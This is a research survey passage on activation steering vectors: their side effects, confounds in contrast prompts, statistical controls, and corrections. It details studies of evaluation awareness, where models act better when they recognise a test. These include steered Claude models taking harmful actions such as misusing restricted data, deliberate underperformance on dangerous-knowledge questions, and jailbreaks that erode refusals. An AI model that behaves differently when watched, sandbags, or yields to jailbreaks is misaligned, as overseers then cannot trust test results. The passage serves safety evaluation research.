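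Side effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The effects can differ because the effect of A's vector on B is $g_B \cdot v_A$ and the effect of B's vector on A is $g_A \cdot v_B$, which need not be equal. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot predict such differences. Measures of vector similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and a low cosine similarity with a refusal vector was not evidence that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

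These results depend on the scoring model. One author rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the model's scores, and the two sets of ratings agreed closely enough to meet the preset standard on only four.

Side effects can also be much larger on unusual prompts. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same. Control specificity means that closely related behaviours do, and robust specificity means that those related behaviours also hold up when the prompts change. Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as one for a realistic prop knife. They included refusals of truly harmful requests among the positive examples, to protect that behaviour. The difference of means gave these results:

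| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

A jailbreak is text that someone adds to a request to get around a model's safety training. An audit using only ordinary harmful requests would have shown a loss of at most 8 percentage points, compared with 15 to 28 with jailbreaks. Most of these models were already closer to complying with a jailbreak, so the same steering may have changed more answers.

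*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares activation steering with prompting, which also has side effects, by measuring language quality, capabilities, safety and reliability in two models. No activation steering method achieved more of the intended effect than prompting without also causing more side effects overall.

### Vectors and vocabulary in mathematics

For most concepts, nobody knows exactly what a correct vector should look like. Mathematics is a partial exception because definitions fix how its concepts relate. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) built vectors for 201 mathematical concepts by averaging the activations on 35 to 90 texts about each concept and subtracting the average over all concepts.

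Abelian groups are a special case of groups, so texts about abelian groups should activate the "group" vector more than the vector of an unrelated structure equally far away in the network of definitions. They should also activate the "group" vector more than texts about groups activate the "abelian group" vector. In four models, predictions of the first kind held in 49% to 55% of comparisons and those of the second kind in 54% to 59%, and none of these results differed reliably from chance. The vectors did, however, reflect how far apart two concepts are.

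Gangloff then repeated the analysis without a language model, using only statistics of the words and word pairs in each text. These statistics reflected the distances at least as well as the vectors had. Once Gangloff removed the part of the vectors' results that word statistics could predict, no relation to distance remained. Clusters of related concepts therefore don't show that the vectors encode mathematical structure, because similar vocabulary would produce the same clusters.

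The vectors contain information besides vocabulary. When word statistics scored two texts about equally, the vectors ranked the text about the right concept above the other 59% to 64% of the time.

The models also represented the relation that the vectors didn't capture. A probe trained on statements such as "x is a c" could usually distinguish true statements from near misses. Gangloff obtained much better vectors by changing the contrast to use questions about whether an object belongs to a structure. Gangloff read the activation at the object's name and subtracted the average for objects that don't belong. On such questions, these vectors ranked a member above a non-member 82% to 89% of the time, compared with 44% to 52% for the original vectors.

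### Putting a vector into words

Audits with fixed measures can only find side effects that someone thought to measure. Describing the vector itself might reveal a confound that nobody suspected.

One method is to check which word the vector promotes. For each candidate name, Gangloff estimated the direction that most raises the model's probability of writing it, then checked which name's direction was closest to the vector. In the larger of two models, with 12 single-token candidates from the same field, the correct name came first 78% of the time for emotions and 28% for mathematical concepts, compared with 8% for guessing. A vector that fails this test can still detect its concept.

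Another method is to rank texts by how strongly they activate the vector and read the top ones. In Gangloff's collection, a text about the intended concept ranked above a text about a different concept 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 98% for a method that used only word statistics. The vector's rate is well above chance, but with about 200 concepts in the collection, many of the top texts could still be about something else.

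A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added steering vectors for 58 concepts to Qwen3 8B while the model read web documents. A language model then judged whether each description was noticeably about the added concept. The baseline autoencoder named concepts more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on, probably because the vectors were added at layer 12. Giving it many layers at once also helped.

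This test measures whether a description mentions the intended concept. A vector with a large confound could still get a perfect score, and a description would not score higher for mentioning the confound. The descriptions also often contain false claims, and further training to reduce these made the tool less sensitive to steering. An unexpected theme in a description is therefore tentative evidence, which a researcher can check by measuring that theme in steered responses.

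*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) comes closer to listing what a vector contains. The method pairs similar token activations from the positive and negative texts and uses a sparse autoencoder to break their differences into component directions. The researchers steer with each component separately, and a language model names the component based on the resulting text. This could show, for example, that a "formality" vector also contains a component for long sentences. Because the names are based on the steered model's output, they may not match what the components represent inside the model.

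### What each control excludes

An audit result also needs a comparison, because steering can change a score for reasons unrelated to the vector's meaning. Different controls exclude different explanations:

| Control | Explanation it can exclude | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | The behaviour would have appeared anyway | Any strong push causes it |
| Random direction of the same length | Any push of that length causes it | The vector disturbs the model more than a random one does |
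| Random direction with the same disturbance | General disturbance causes it | A confound causes it |
| Vector from shuffled labels | The procedure finds such a direction in any grouping of these prompts | A confound that accompanies the true labels causes it |
| Vector from filler text | Adding any text to the instruction causes it | Something else in the instruction's meaning causes it |
| Constant added to the output scores | The vector only promotes certain words | A confound changes the content |
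| Vector for a competing concept | Something both concepts share causes it | A confound on only one side causes it |

Random directions sometimes shift scores. Ong and colleagues found that they changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, although this check was small. In Xu and Sun's experiment, random directions of the same length as the framework vectors lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one, moving the balance between the two by about a tenth as much as prompting did. A researcher who compared a Kantian vector only with the unsteered model could mistake this drift for an effect of the vector's Kantian content. Comparing the Kantian vector with the utilitarian one largely removes the drift, because both vectors cause it.

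A vector built from shuffled labels can still perform well when a strong irrelevant feature dominates the activations. Yuan and Vlachos randomly reassigned successes and failures and still got a vector that reversed every answer in the test. Shuffling 100 successes and 100 failures typically leaves the two groups about 7 percentage points apart in their output labels. Because the researchers rescale each vector to a standard length before adding it, even that small imbalance could become a full-strength push toward one label. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, which rules out general disturbance as the cause. The content-free directions in the factorial study of evaluation awareness showed the same problem.

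In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used a more careful version of this control. They looked for a direction that separates conversations where a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects from conversations where it keeps it. They shuffled these outcomes only among conversations about the same question, so a direction that only separated easy questions from hard ones would score no better on the real outcomes than on the shuffled ones. To pass, a direction had to rank a random pair of conversations correctly at least 70% of the time and clearly beat the shuffled versions. Directions from three of eight models passed.

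A failure to find a direction needs a control too, because a broken procedure would also find nothing. Aamir and Bin Adil applied the same steps to an easy distinction, whether the user had objected at all, and got perfect separation in all eight models. A broken procedure therefore doesn't explain the five failures, although the procedure could still have missed a weak direction.

They then removed the directions from the models' activations. In Qwen2.5 7B, which had the strongest direction, the model reversed 4.8 percentage points fewer correct answers, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 8.3. As a control, they removed a direction that had failed the test in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The reduction was 2.1 points, and its interval included zero. The comparison is weak because the control direction came from a different model and the two intervals overlap. Removing a failed direction and a random one from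 the 7B model would be a better comparison.

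## Case reports from tests for evaluation awareness

Developers steer a model against evaluation awareness to estimate how it would act if it did not think it was being tested. A safety test might give a model the chance to delete evidence of its own misconduct. If the model refuses because it has recognised the test, the refusal is poor evidence of what it would do in deployment. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding the responses that mention one doesn't solve the problem. Developers therefore build a vector for evaluation awareness, subtract it from the model's activations and run the test again.

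After this subtraction, a model usually mentions testing less often. That could happen for several reasons, depending on what the vector contains:

| What the vector mainly captures | Belief that this is a test | Harmful actions after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| The belief itself | Falls | Rise if the model behaves better in tests |
| Fiction | May fall | May rise, or fall if the model had been playing along with a story |
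| Suspicion or danger | May fall | May rise even if the belief never affected behaviour |
| Readiness to mention tests | Stays the same | Stay the same |

The new rate of harmful actions estimates deployment behaviour only if the vector mainly captures the belief itself.

### Fourteen vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports an early use of this method before a model's release. Four of its vectors each came from a single pair of contrast prompts. One pair contrasts a "fictional scenario" with a "real scenario", and another contrasts a hypothetical situation with the current one. In the pair called Testing vs. Conversation, the assistant is either "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" or "having a conversation with a user". In the fourth pair, the positive prompt has a sentence about testing before a greeting, and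 the negative prompt has nothing before the greeting.

The two sides of these pairs also differ in other ways. Testing vs. Conversation contrasts simulated with real, and in the pair with the greeting, only one side has an instruction.

Ten more vectors were features from a sparse autoencoder. Four of these, including "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text", had become more active on tests of harmful behaviour as training progressed. Anthropic found the other six less systematically, partly by looking for features that aligned with the contrast vectors, so agreement between the two kinds of vector is not fully independent evidence.

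The main test had 100 invented scenarios. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in more than 80% of them and never took a harmful action. Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made it mention testing significantly less often. The rate of harmful actions rose to 8% or 9% at most, and for most vectors it was zero or between 1% and 5%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in about 11% of scenarios without steering. Ten random autoencoder features reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no harmful actions.

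Those random features had the same length as the ten chosen features, so they are a good control for the chosen features. They are a weaker control for the contrast vectors because Anthropic did not equalise the lengths of those vectors, and one may have had more effect than another only because it was longer.

Small differences between vectors are also weak evidence on their own. In an exact test on paired results, the probability of five changes all going in the same direction by chance is $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.063$, and for six it is 0.031. A vector that produced harmful actions in five scenarios or fewer is therefore not significantly different from no steering at the usual 5% level. Chance is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, since none of the ten random features produced any harmful actions.

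The effect also varied between tests. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in all 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and steering raised its harmful actions from none to one or a few. In a test about financial crimes, it mentioned testing only 10% of the time, and harmful actions stayed at zero under steering. An earlier training snapshot was more sensitive to steering, and with some vectors it behaved worse than Sonnet 4.

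Anthropic considered whether its vectors combined evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, and judged this less likely because the contrast prompts do not mention good or bad conduct. But a model can infer things that a prompt does not mention, as readers do in survey experiments. The name of the "fake or suspicious content" feature also suggests a confound. It promotes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious", so subtracting it could make a model less alert to wrongdoing whether or not the model suspects a test.

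In one scenario, subtracting this feature led Sonnet 4.5 to train a system on user data marked "do not use". The model wrote that it was violating the data policy, so it had noticed the wrongdoing. It may have acted anyway because it no longer suspected a test, or because steering had weakened its caution more generally.

### A model with a known deployment behaviour

Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would have acted if it had believed the scenarios were real, so the steered results can't be compared with a known answer. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin et al., 2025) created a case with a known answer by training a model to behave differently in tests.

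Hua and colleagues trained the model to write type hints (notes in Python code about the kind of data a function expects) more often during evaluation than in deployment, which is a harmless behaviour. They first trained it on documents that described this habit and presented a particular cue as a sure sign of a test. They then strengthened the habit with expert iteration, in which a model learns from selected examples of its own output.

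Steering away from evaluation awareness made the model act as it did in deployment, even when the cue was present. The researchers had built the vector from the original model, before this training, so it could not have captured the link between tests and type hints from the contrast prompts. Steering must have changed something that the original model already represented and that affected whether the trained model wrote type hints.

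This is good evidence that such a vector can capture something close to a belief about testing, but it may also capture other things. Type hints have no moral significance, so a vector that combined evaluation awareness with caution would probably have given the same result in this experiment. But in a scenario about deleting evidence, steering with that vector would make the model's good behaviour seem more dependent on recognising the test than it was.

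The training also tied the behaviour to an explicit idea of evaluation and to one obvious cue. A model that learned to behave well in tests through ordinary training may respond to many weaker cues and may never form a single belief that controls its behaviour.

### Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and later models

In its next round of tests, on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used contrasting system prompts from Hua and colleagues. It averaged a variety of these prompts into one vector and built a second by adding a generic user message to the same prompts. It also kept the Testing vs. Conversation and fictional-versus-real pairs and again used some autoencoder features.

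The effects were smaller this time. In automated audits, where another model leads the tested model through a long scenario, most vectors modestly increased harmful behaviour. Anthropic found that random features had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the increase came from the general disturbance that steering causes. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, some vectors slightly increased harmful actions and random features did not. On questions about deceiving or flattering users, subtracting some of the vectors improved the model's behaviour.

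Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness influenced Opus 4.5 less than Sonnet 4.5. That may be true, since it had removed training scenarios that resembled the tests. But it had also changed the steering vectors and some of the tests, and acknowledged that the results were not directly comparable. A weaker effect could mean either that Opus 4.5 relied less on recognising tests or that the vectors captured its recognition less well.

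The vectors' effects differed more clearly in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic used the same four kinds of contrast, scaled the vectors in the same way and steered at every layer. For the controls, it used pairs of ordinary sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. In the audits, only the Testing vs. Conversation vector clearly increased harmful behaviour. The other three, including both built from the varied system prompts, had much smaller effects.

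A developer who used only the averaged vector would have concluded that Opus 4.6 behaves much the same whether or not it recognises a test, while using the Testing vs. Conversation vector would have suggested that recognition partly restrains the model. Noël's 36 directions for evaluation awareness had already shown how much such a vector depends on wording, and here the wording also changed the result of a safety test.

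The larger effect may not be the more accurate one. Subtracting the Testing vs. Conversation vector pushes the model away from "testing" and "simulated" and toward an ordinary conversation with a user. Cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts increased the most, possibly because the model tends to be more helpful in ordinary conversation. The averaged vectors should reflect less of what is peculiar to any one pair, but they may also miss the particular way Opus 4.6 recognises these scenarios. Varying "testing" and "simulated" separately would help distinguish these explanations.

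Anthropic also suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, and that it may do this in deployment too. In that case, steering with even a perfect vector for the belief that it is being tested would remove a safeguard present in deployment, and the steered model would behave worse than the deployed one.

Anthropic repeated the steering test on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and found a slight effect on behaviour. On Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, steering with three contrast vectors increased deception more than it had in earlier models. The same prompts produce a different vector in each model, so the larger increase could come from a change in how much the model relies on recognising tests or in what the vector contains.

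### Suppressing the mention without the belief

Researchers have proposed matching the two sides of the contrast more closely. One could pair a real user's request with an artificial test that simulates nearly the same situation, so that the only intended difference is whether the request is real. However, this difference will appear in the activations only if the model detects it, and current open-weight models may miss such subtle hints. Explicit labels such as "real scenario" and "fictional scenario" avoid this problem, but the vector may then capture the meaning of the label instead of the model's own judgement about its situation.

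Another proposal is to steer at several layers until the model stops mentioning tests, which might give more confidence that it no longer recognises them. The objection is that a vector can also make a model less willing to say controversial things or discuss what influences its decisions, so the model could stop mentioning tests while still believing it is in one. Defenders of the proposal reply that a vector built from descriptions of the situation should affect both the mentions and the belief, unlike one built from examples of models mentioning tests.

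The results for Opus 4.6 give some support to each side. Anthropic took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses in the blackmail test and interpreted them with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. It counted a response as aware if any of the 50 interpretations mentioned being in an evaluation. Steering almost eliminated stated awareness and substantially reduced unstated awareness, which still remained fairly high.

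Counting a response as aware because of a single token makes the rate after steering hard to interpret. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness for 1% of tokens, independently, it would misclassify $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$ of responses. With an error rate of 5%, it would misclassify 92%. The drop in the rate after steering is more informative than the rate that remained.

Mentions and recognition of evaluations can also move in opposite directions without steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute. When testers asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer who counted only mentions would have concluded that the newer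 model was less aware.

### Detecting, stating and controlling

The same direction can detect tests and make a model talk about them, but fail to predict when the model will mention them without steering. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compares detection, steering and prediction in six open-weight models, using a direction built from the 16 prompt pairs of Hua and colleagues. At the best layer, the direction separated benchmark questions from real user requests with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But its correlation with whether a model mentioned evaluation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models the highest correlation was lower than random directions reached.

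The low correlations partly reflect how seldom the models mentioned evaluation. If a share $p$ of responses mention it and a probe ranks all of those above the rest, the rank correlation is only

$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

At a rate of 5%, close to that of the two Qwen3 models, even a perfect probe would have a correlation of only 0.38. The comparison with random directions is therefore better evidence than the correlation that detecting an evaluation and stating that it is one are separate.

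Steering toward evaluation nevertheless made the models mention it more. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose by up to about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The researchers used vectors up to the length of the average activation, whereas Anthropic steered Opus 4.5 with a quarter of that length. Steering this strong might make a model talk about evaluators without changing what it believes about its situation.

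Donnelly and colleagues tried to separate the belief from the words. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it thought it was under evaluation, and to leave evaluation out of its written reasoning. Unlike the model with the type hints, it had to infer this from ordinary features of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers with the sign, after different statements in the system prompt or after steering toward deployment with the vector from the 16 pairs:

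| Prompts | No intervention | Told it is deployed | Told it is not under evaluation | Steered toward deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 63.2 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| WildChat (real user requests) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Steering worked well on real user requests, but the sign remained in most of the MMLU and TruthfulQA answers. Steering that works with a trained cue may therefore fail when a model recognises tests from their format. The choice of opposite also mattered a lot in the two system prompts. Telling the model that it was not under evaluation almost eliminated the sign, while telling it that it was deployed hardly changed its answers to exam questions, perhaps because people can also test a deployed model.

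The steering vector also predicted the sign no better than guessing, with a median AUROC of 0.485 across four sets of prompts when measured just before the model began to reason. It reached 0.931 on BBH, but the opening word of the prompt alone predicted the sign there with an AUROC of 0.973. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661.

The sign is an imperfect measure of belief. It correlated with the original model's remarks about test-like questions (0.42) but not with its remarks about being tested for bad intentions (−0.09). It appeared in only 5% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. The trained trait therefore reflects recognition of exam questions more than the suspicion of a trap that concerned Anthropic.

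An earlier experiment found that a direction that detects evaluation prompts can be poor at steering the model. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built a probe that detected evaluation prompts in Llama 3.3 70B with an AUROC of 0.816. They then told the model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a statement about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

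Autoencoder features recovered up to 25%, but an unrelated feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 21%. The questions have four options, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy and a recovery of

$$\frac{25 - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6} \approx 22\%.$$

Steering with these features may therefore have disrupted the deliberate choice of wrong answers without restoring the model's knowledge.

### From format to context

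The cues that models use to recognise a test also seem to change with model size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as evaluation or deployment and explain why. In models below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial details, such as multiple-choice options and made-up names. At around 12 billion, this share fell to about 60%, while about 35% of the reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or inferring the prompt's purpose.

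A second method gave a similar result. In the smaller of two Phi-3 models, the most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the evidence for "evaluation", compared with about 45% in the larger one, so the larger model drew on more of the prompt. This result does not depend on the models' explanations, which may not reflect how they decided.

Singh and Chaudhary then tried to change the labels of 200 prompts that the models had classified as evaluation. Steering alone changed 27% of the labels on average, rewriting the prompts changed 48%, and doing both changed about 71%. Steering worked better in Gemma 3 12B (39%) than in the 1B and 4B versions (17.5% and 15.5%). A vector built from statements about testing may miss much of what a small model detects from format alone.

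These figures measure how the models labeled prompts, and a model might change its label without changing its behavior. The largest model tested has 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in the much larger models that developers steer in safety tests. If the trend does continue, contrast prompts that isolate evaluation awareness in a small model could capture only part of it in a larger one.

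## Trials of ways to correct the prompt sample

The table orders the main corrections by what a developer must know to use them. If she knows that a steering vector encodes prompt length, she can write new prompts that hold length fixed. If she suspects a confound but can't name it, she needs a method for finding it. If the prompts have no confound but cover the wrong topics, she needs to know what users will ask.

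| Correction | What the researcher must know | Evidence on steering |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, balancing, swapping labels | The confound | Common practice, but few tests isolate it |
| Comparing within contexts | The context of every example | Tested in several small models |
| Projecting away shared variation | Examples of several other concepts | Tested on four benchmarks |
| Filtering with an autoencoder | Nothing about the confound | Tested on few prompts |
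| Weighting examples by influence | Clear examples of the concept | Mixed results |
| Weighting topics by importance | The deployment mix | Mostly borrowed from statistics |

### Confounds that someone can name

Balancing makes a feature equally common on the two sides, and matching also holds it fixed within each pair. Either one brings the imbalance $p_j^+ - p_j^-$ to zero. *Persona Non Grata* matches its sentence pairs for length, topic and syntax, but steering toward some harmless-sounding traits still weakened refusals in one model.

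Researchers can match the two sides of each contrast pair as they generate it. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers models toward a particular language, keeps the intent, names and numbers of each prompt the same across two languages. It discards pairs whose lengths differ greatly and prompts that are mostly code or web addresses. Ong and colleagues put each prompt into one shared template, once with the behaviour expressed and once with it suppressed. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, a language model writes both responses in a pair to the same instruction. However, the template for the positive response requires the model to include the concept even if the result is not fully coherent. The positive responses may therefore be less coherent than the negative ones, and sharing an instruction doesn't correct that.

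For multiple-choice questions, researchers usually correct the sample by swapping the answer labels. If they assign the letters at random in 250 questions, the share of "(A)" answers will still typically differ by about 6 percentage points between the two sides. Running every question in both orders eliminates the difference. "Yes" and "No" are harder to swap because the researcher has to reword the question, which can introduce a new confound. Even equal shares may not be enough, since the "Yes" bias that Tan and colleagues found persisted after they had randomised the answers.

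Researchers can also balance the sample after writing the prompts, as long as some prompts break the confound. In the earlier example, 90 of 100 positive prompts and 10 of 100 negative prompts are long. The researcher can compute one difference of means among the long prompts and another among the short ones, then average the two. Each difference compares prompts of the same length, so the length shift cancels. The result is noisier, because each comparison has only 10 prompts on one side. With the noise level assumed earlier, the cosine similarity with the concept rises from 0.51 to about 0.73, compared with 0.87 for 200 newly balanced prompts.

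*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) develops a more elaborate version of this idea, called Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE). It needs each example to be labelled with its context, such as whether a request is direct or wrapped in role-play. CARE fits a classifier with one direction shared by all contexts and a separate direction for each context, at right angles to the shared one. This should separate what the concept has in common across contexts from what is particular to each.

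To test it, they made the context predict the concept in 95% of the training examples and then weakened or reversed that link in the test examples. These are the percentages of harmful and harmless requests that three directions classified correctly in Gemma 2B:

| Direction | Link as in training | No link | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 94.7 | 69.3 | 44.0 |
| GroupDRO | 94.3 | 71.1 | 47.1 |
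| CARE, shared direction | 91.0 | 86.8 | 81.5 |

GroupDRO, an existing method that also uses the context labels, gives more weight during training to the contexts with the largest errors. When the link reversed, GroupDRO and two other methods that look for one direction suited to every context did little better than the difference of means. CARE was only a partial remedy, with a best accuracy under reversal of about 50% in Qwen2.5 7B.

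The advantage was smaller for steering. Karlekar and colleagues measured how much each direction raised the likelihood of the opposite continuation, such as a plural verb after a singular subject. A CARE direction did best in 19 of 30 settings, and the difference of means did best in the other 11. In one test on GPT-2 with the link reversed, the difference of means identified grammatical number correctly only 6% of the time but still had the best steering score. So a good steering score on one narrow outcome evidently doesn't show that a direction is free of its context.

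All of these corrections can remove part of the concept if the researcher holds the wrong feature fixed. For example, a researcher who counts length as part of thoroughness should not match thorough and careless answers for length. CARE has the same risk when the context is part of the concept's meaning, and it cannot make a comparison within a context that has examples from only one side.

### Constructing matched contrasts automatically

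AutoLexSteer, which asks a model to guess a word from clues, automates the matching for single words. For a target such as "bank", it searches WordNet, a database of word meanings, for related words such as "treasury" and "lender". GPT-4o then selects words close enough to confuse with the target but not synonymous with it, and writes pairs of clue lists for each.

The pairs then go through four filters. A program removes lists that give away the answer, use vague words or differ too much in length. GPT-4o checks the meaning of the remaining clues. A probe then tests whether the model's activations distinguish the two lists, and a last step merges near-duplicates. The probe doesn't show why the lists are distinguishable, so a confound that the other checks missed would help a pair pass the probe test.

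Wang and colleagues tested the vectors on sentence beginnings and had a language model rate each completion from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the target. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score over 15 target words was 1.28 on sentences that already called for the target and 0.66 on sentences that called for the related word, which is a harder test. On unrelated sentences, where the vectors should have no effect, the score was 0.18 and the text became only slightly less predictable. A baseline built from the model's input representations of the words scored 0.43, 0.21 and 0.24 on the same three kinds of sentence, and disrupted the text about ten times as much or more.

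They also adapted the method to two behaviours. For refusal, they chose three alternatives by hand (complying, explaining and role-playing), built a vector for each contrast and averaged the three. They did the same for honesty, with flattery, hedging and sidestepping. The table compares the results with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which used multiple-choice questions:

| Method | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests | Honesty about false claims | Disagreement with reasonable claims |
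|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| CAA | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| AutoLexSteer | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

AutoLexSteer produced more of the behaviour than the other method where it was appropriate, and about half as much where it wasn't. Better matching may be the reason, but the two methods also differ in format, the text they use and the number of contrasts they average. Wang and colleagues describe the behavioural results as preliminary.

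### Confounds that nobody has named

Xenos and colleagues replace knowledge of the confound with examples of other concepts. Contrastive Covariance Steering looks for directions along which the target concept's activations are large and those of the other concepts are small, then discards everything else in the vector. It has four steps:

1. **Centre the activations.** Average the activations for each concept $c$ to get $\mu_c$, then average those means to get $\mu_G$. The target's displacement is $\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$. Subtract $\mu_G$ from every activation.
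2. **Form the contrast matrix.** For each concept, compute the scatter matrix $S_c$, the average product of a centred activation with its own transpose. It records both the spread within the concept and the concept's distance from the overall mean. Then subtract the average scatter of the other concepts, multiplied by a weight $r$:
$$A_t = S_t - r\,\overline{S}_{\text{other}}.$$
3. **Keep the leading eigenvectors.** The $k$ eigenvectors of $A_t$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the target's scatter most exceeds the weighted scatter of the others. Put them in the columns of a matrix $W_t$.
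4. **Project the displacement.** The steering vector is
$$v_t = W_t W_t^\top \delta_t.$$

The length example shows what the projection can achieve. Let the target's displacement be (1, 1.6), with a variance of 0.1 along the concept's dimension and 0.46 along length. Suppose the other concepts' prompts vary widely in length, so that their average scatter is 0.1 along the concept's dimension and 4 along length, with no cross term. Then for $r = 1$,

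$$A_t = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 1.6 \\ 1.6 & 3.02 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & 1.6 \\ 1.6 & -0.98 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The method corrects for length without requiring the user to identify it as the problem. Keeping one eigenvector raises the cosine with the concept from 0.53 to 0.87, and keeping three ($r = 3$) raises it to 0.99.

If the length scatter in the other concepts' prompts is also just 0.1, the cosine is only 0.49. Those prompts then provide no evidence that length is irrelevant, so the method includes the confound in the concept. The method works for confounds that also vary in the comparison prompts, as topic did in the planted-topic experiment, but not for confounds found only in the target's prompts.

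The method can also remove too much, including features that the target shares with neighbouring concepts. Joy and surprise are both lively, so a projection that suppresses variation in surprise may remove liveliness from joy. The choice of comparison concepts therefore partly defines the concept, much as the choice of negative prompts does. On 20 AxBench concepts, adding 5 to 10 comparison concepts gave most of the benefit. The average score peaked at 0.814 with 20 comparison concepts and declined with 50, possibly because more of them were related to the target.

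In the main experiment, the method beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, on a scale from 0 to 2 for AxBench and 0 to 100 for the others:

| Method | AxBench concepts | TruthfulQA | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Difference of means | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
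| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Some of this lead comes from tuning. Xenos and colleagues chose $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept, which gave their method more settings to adjust than the difference of means has. With $k = 32$ and $r = 1$ for every concept, it still beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12 combinations, although its AxBench score in Gemma fell to 0.70. The projection also contributed, since applying it to the ordinary difference of means raised the AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36 points across the three models.

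The projection also reduces noise, and a less noisy estimate could raise the score even if the ordinary prompts had no confounds. These gains therefore don't measure how much confounding the projection removed from those prompts. The planted-topic experiment is better evidence on that point.

### Filtering and separating with autoencoders

Another way to clean a vector is to break activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and discard some of them. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) computed each feature's average activity on the positive and negative examples. They kept the features with the largest differences, set the rest to zero, rebuilt the activations and took the difference of means.

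If $\Delta a_j$ is the difference in feature $j$'s average activity between the two sides and $w_j$ is the feature's direction, the features contribute $\sum_j \Delta a_j w_j$ to the original vector. Filtering keeps only the terms with the largest $|\Delta a_j|$, so a confound that differs strongly between the two sides stays. Filtering therefore reduces the noise term of the difference of means and removes weak confounds, but does little against the strong imbalances that cause the most trouble. It can also delete part of a concept that the autoencoder has split into many small features.

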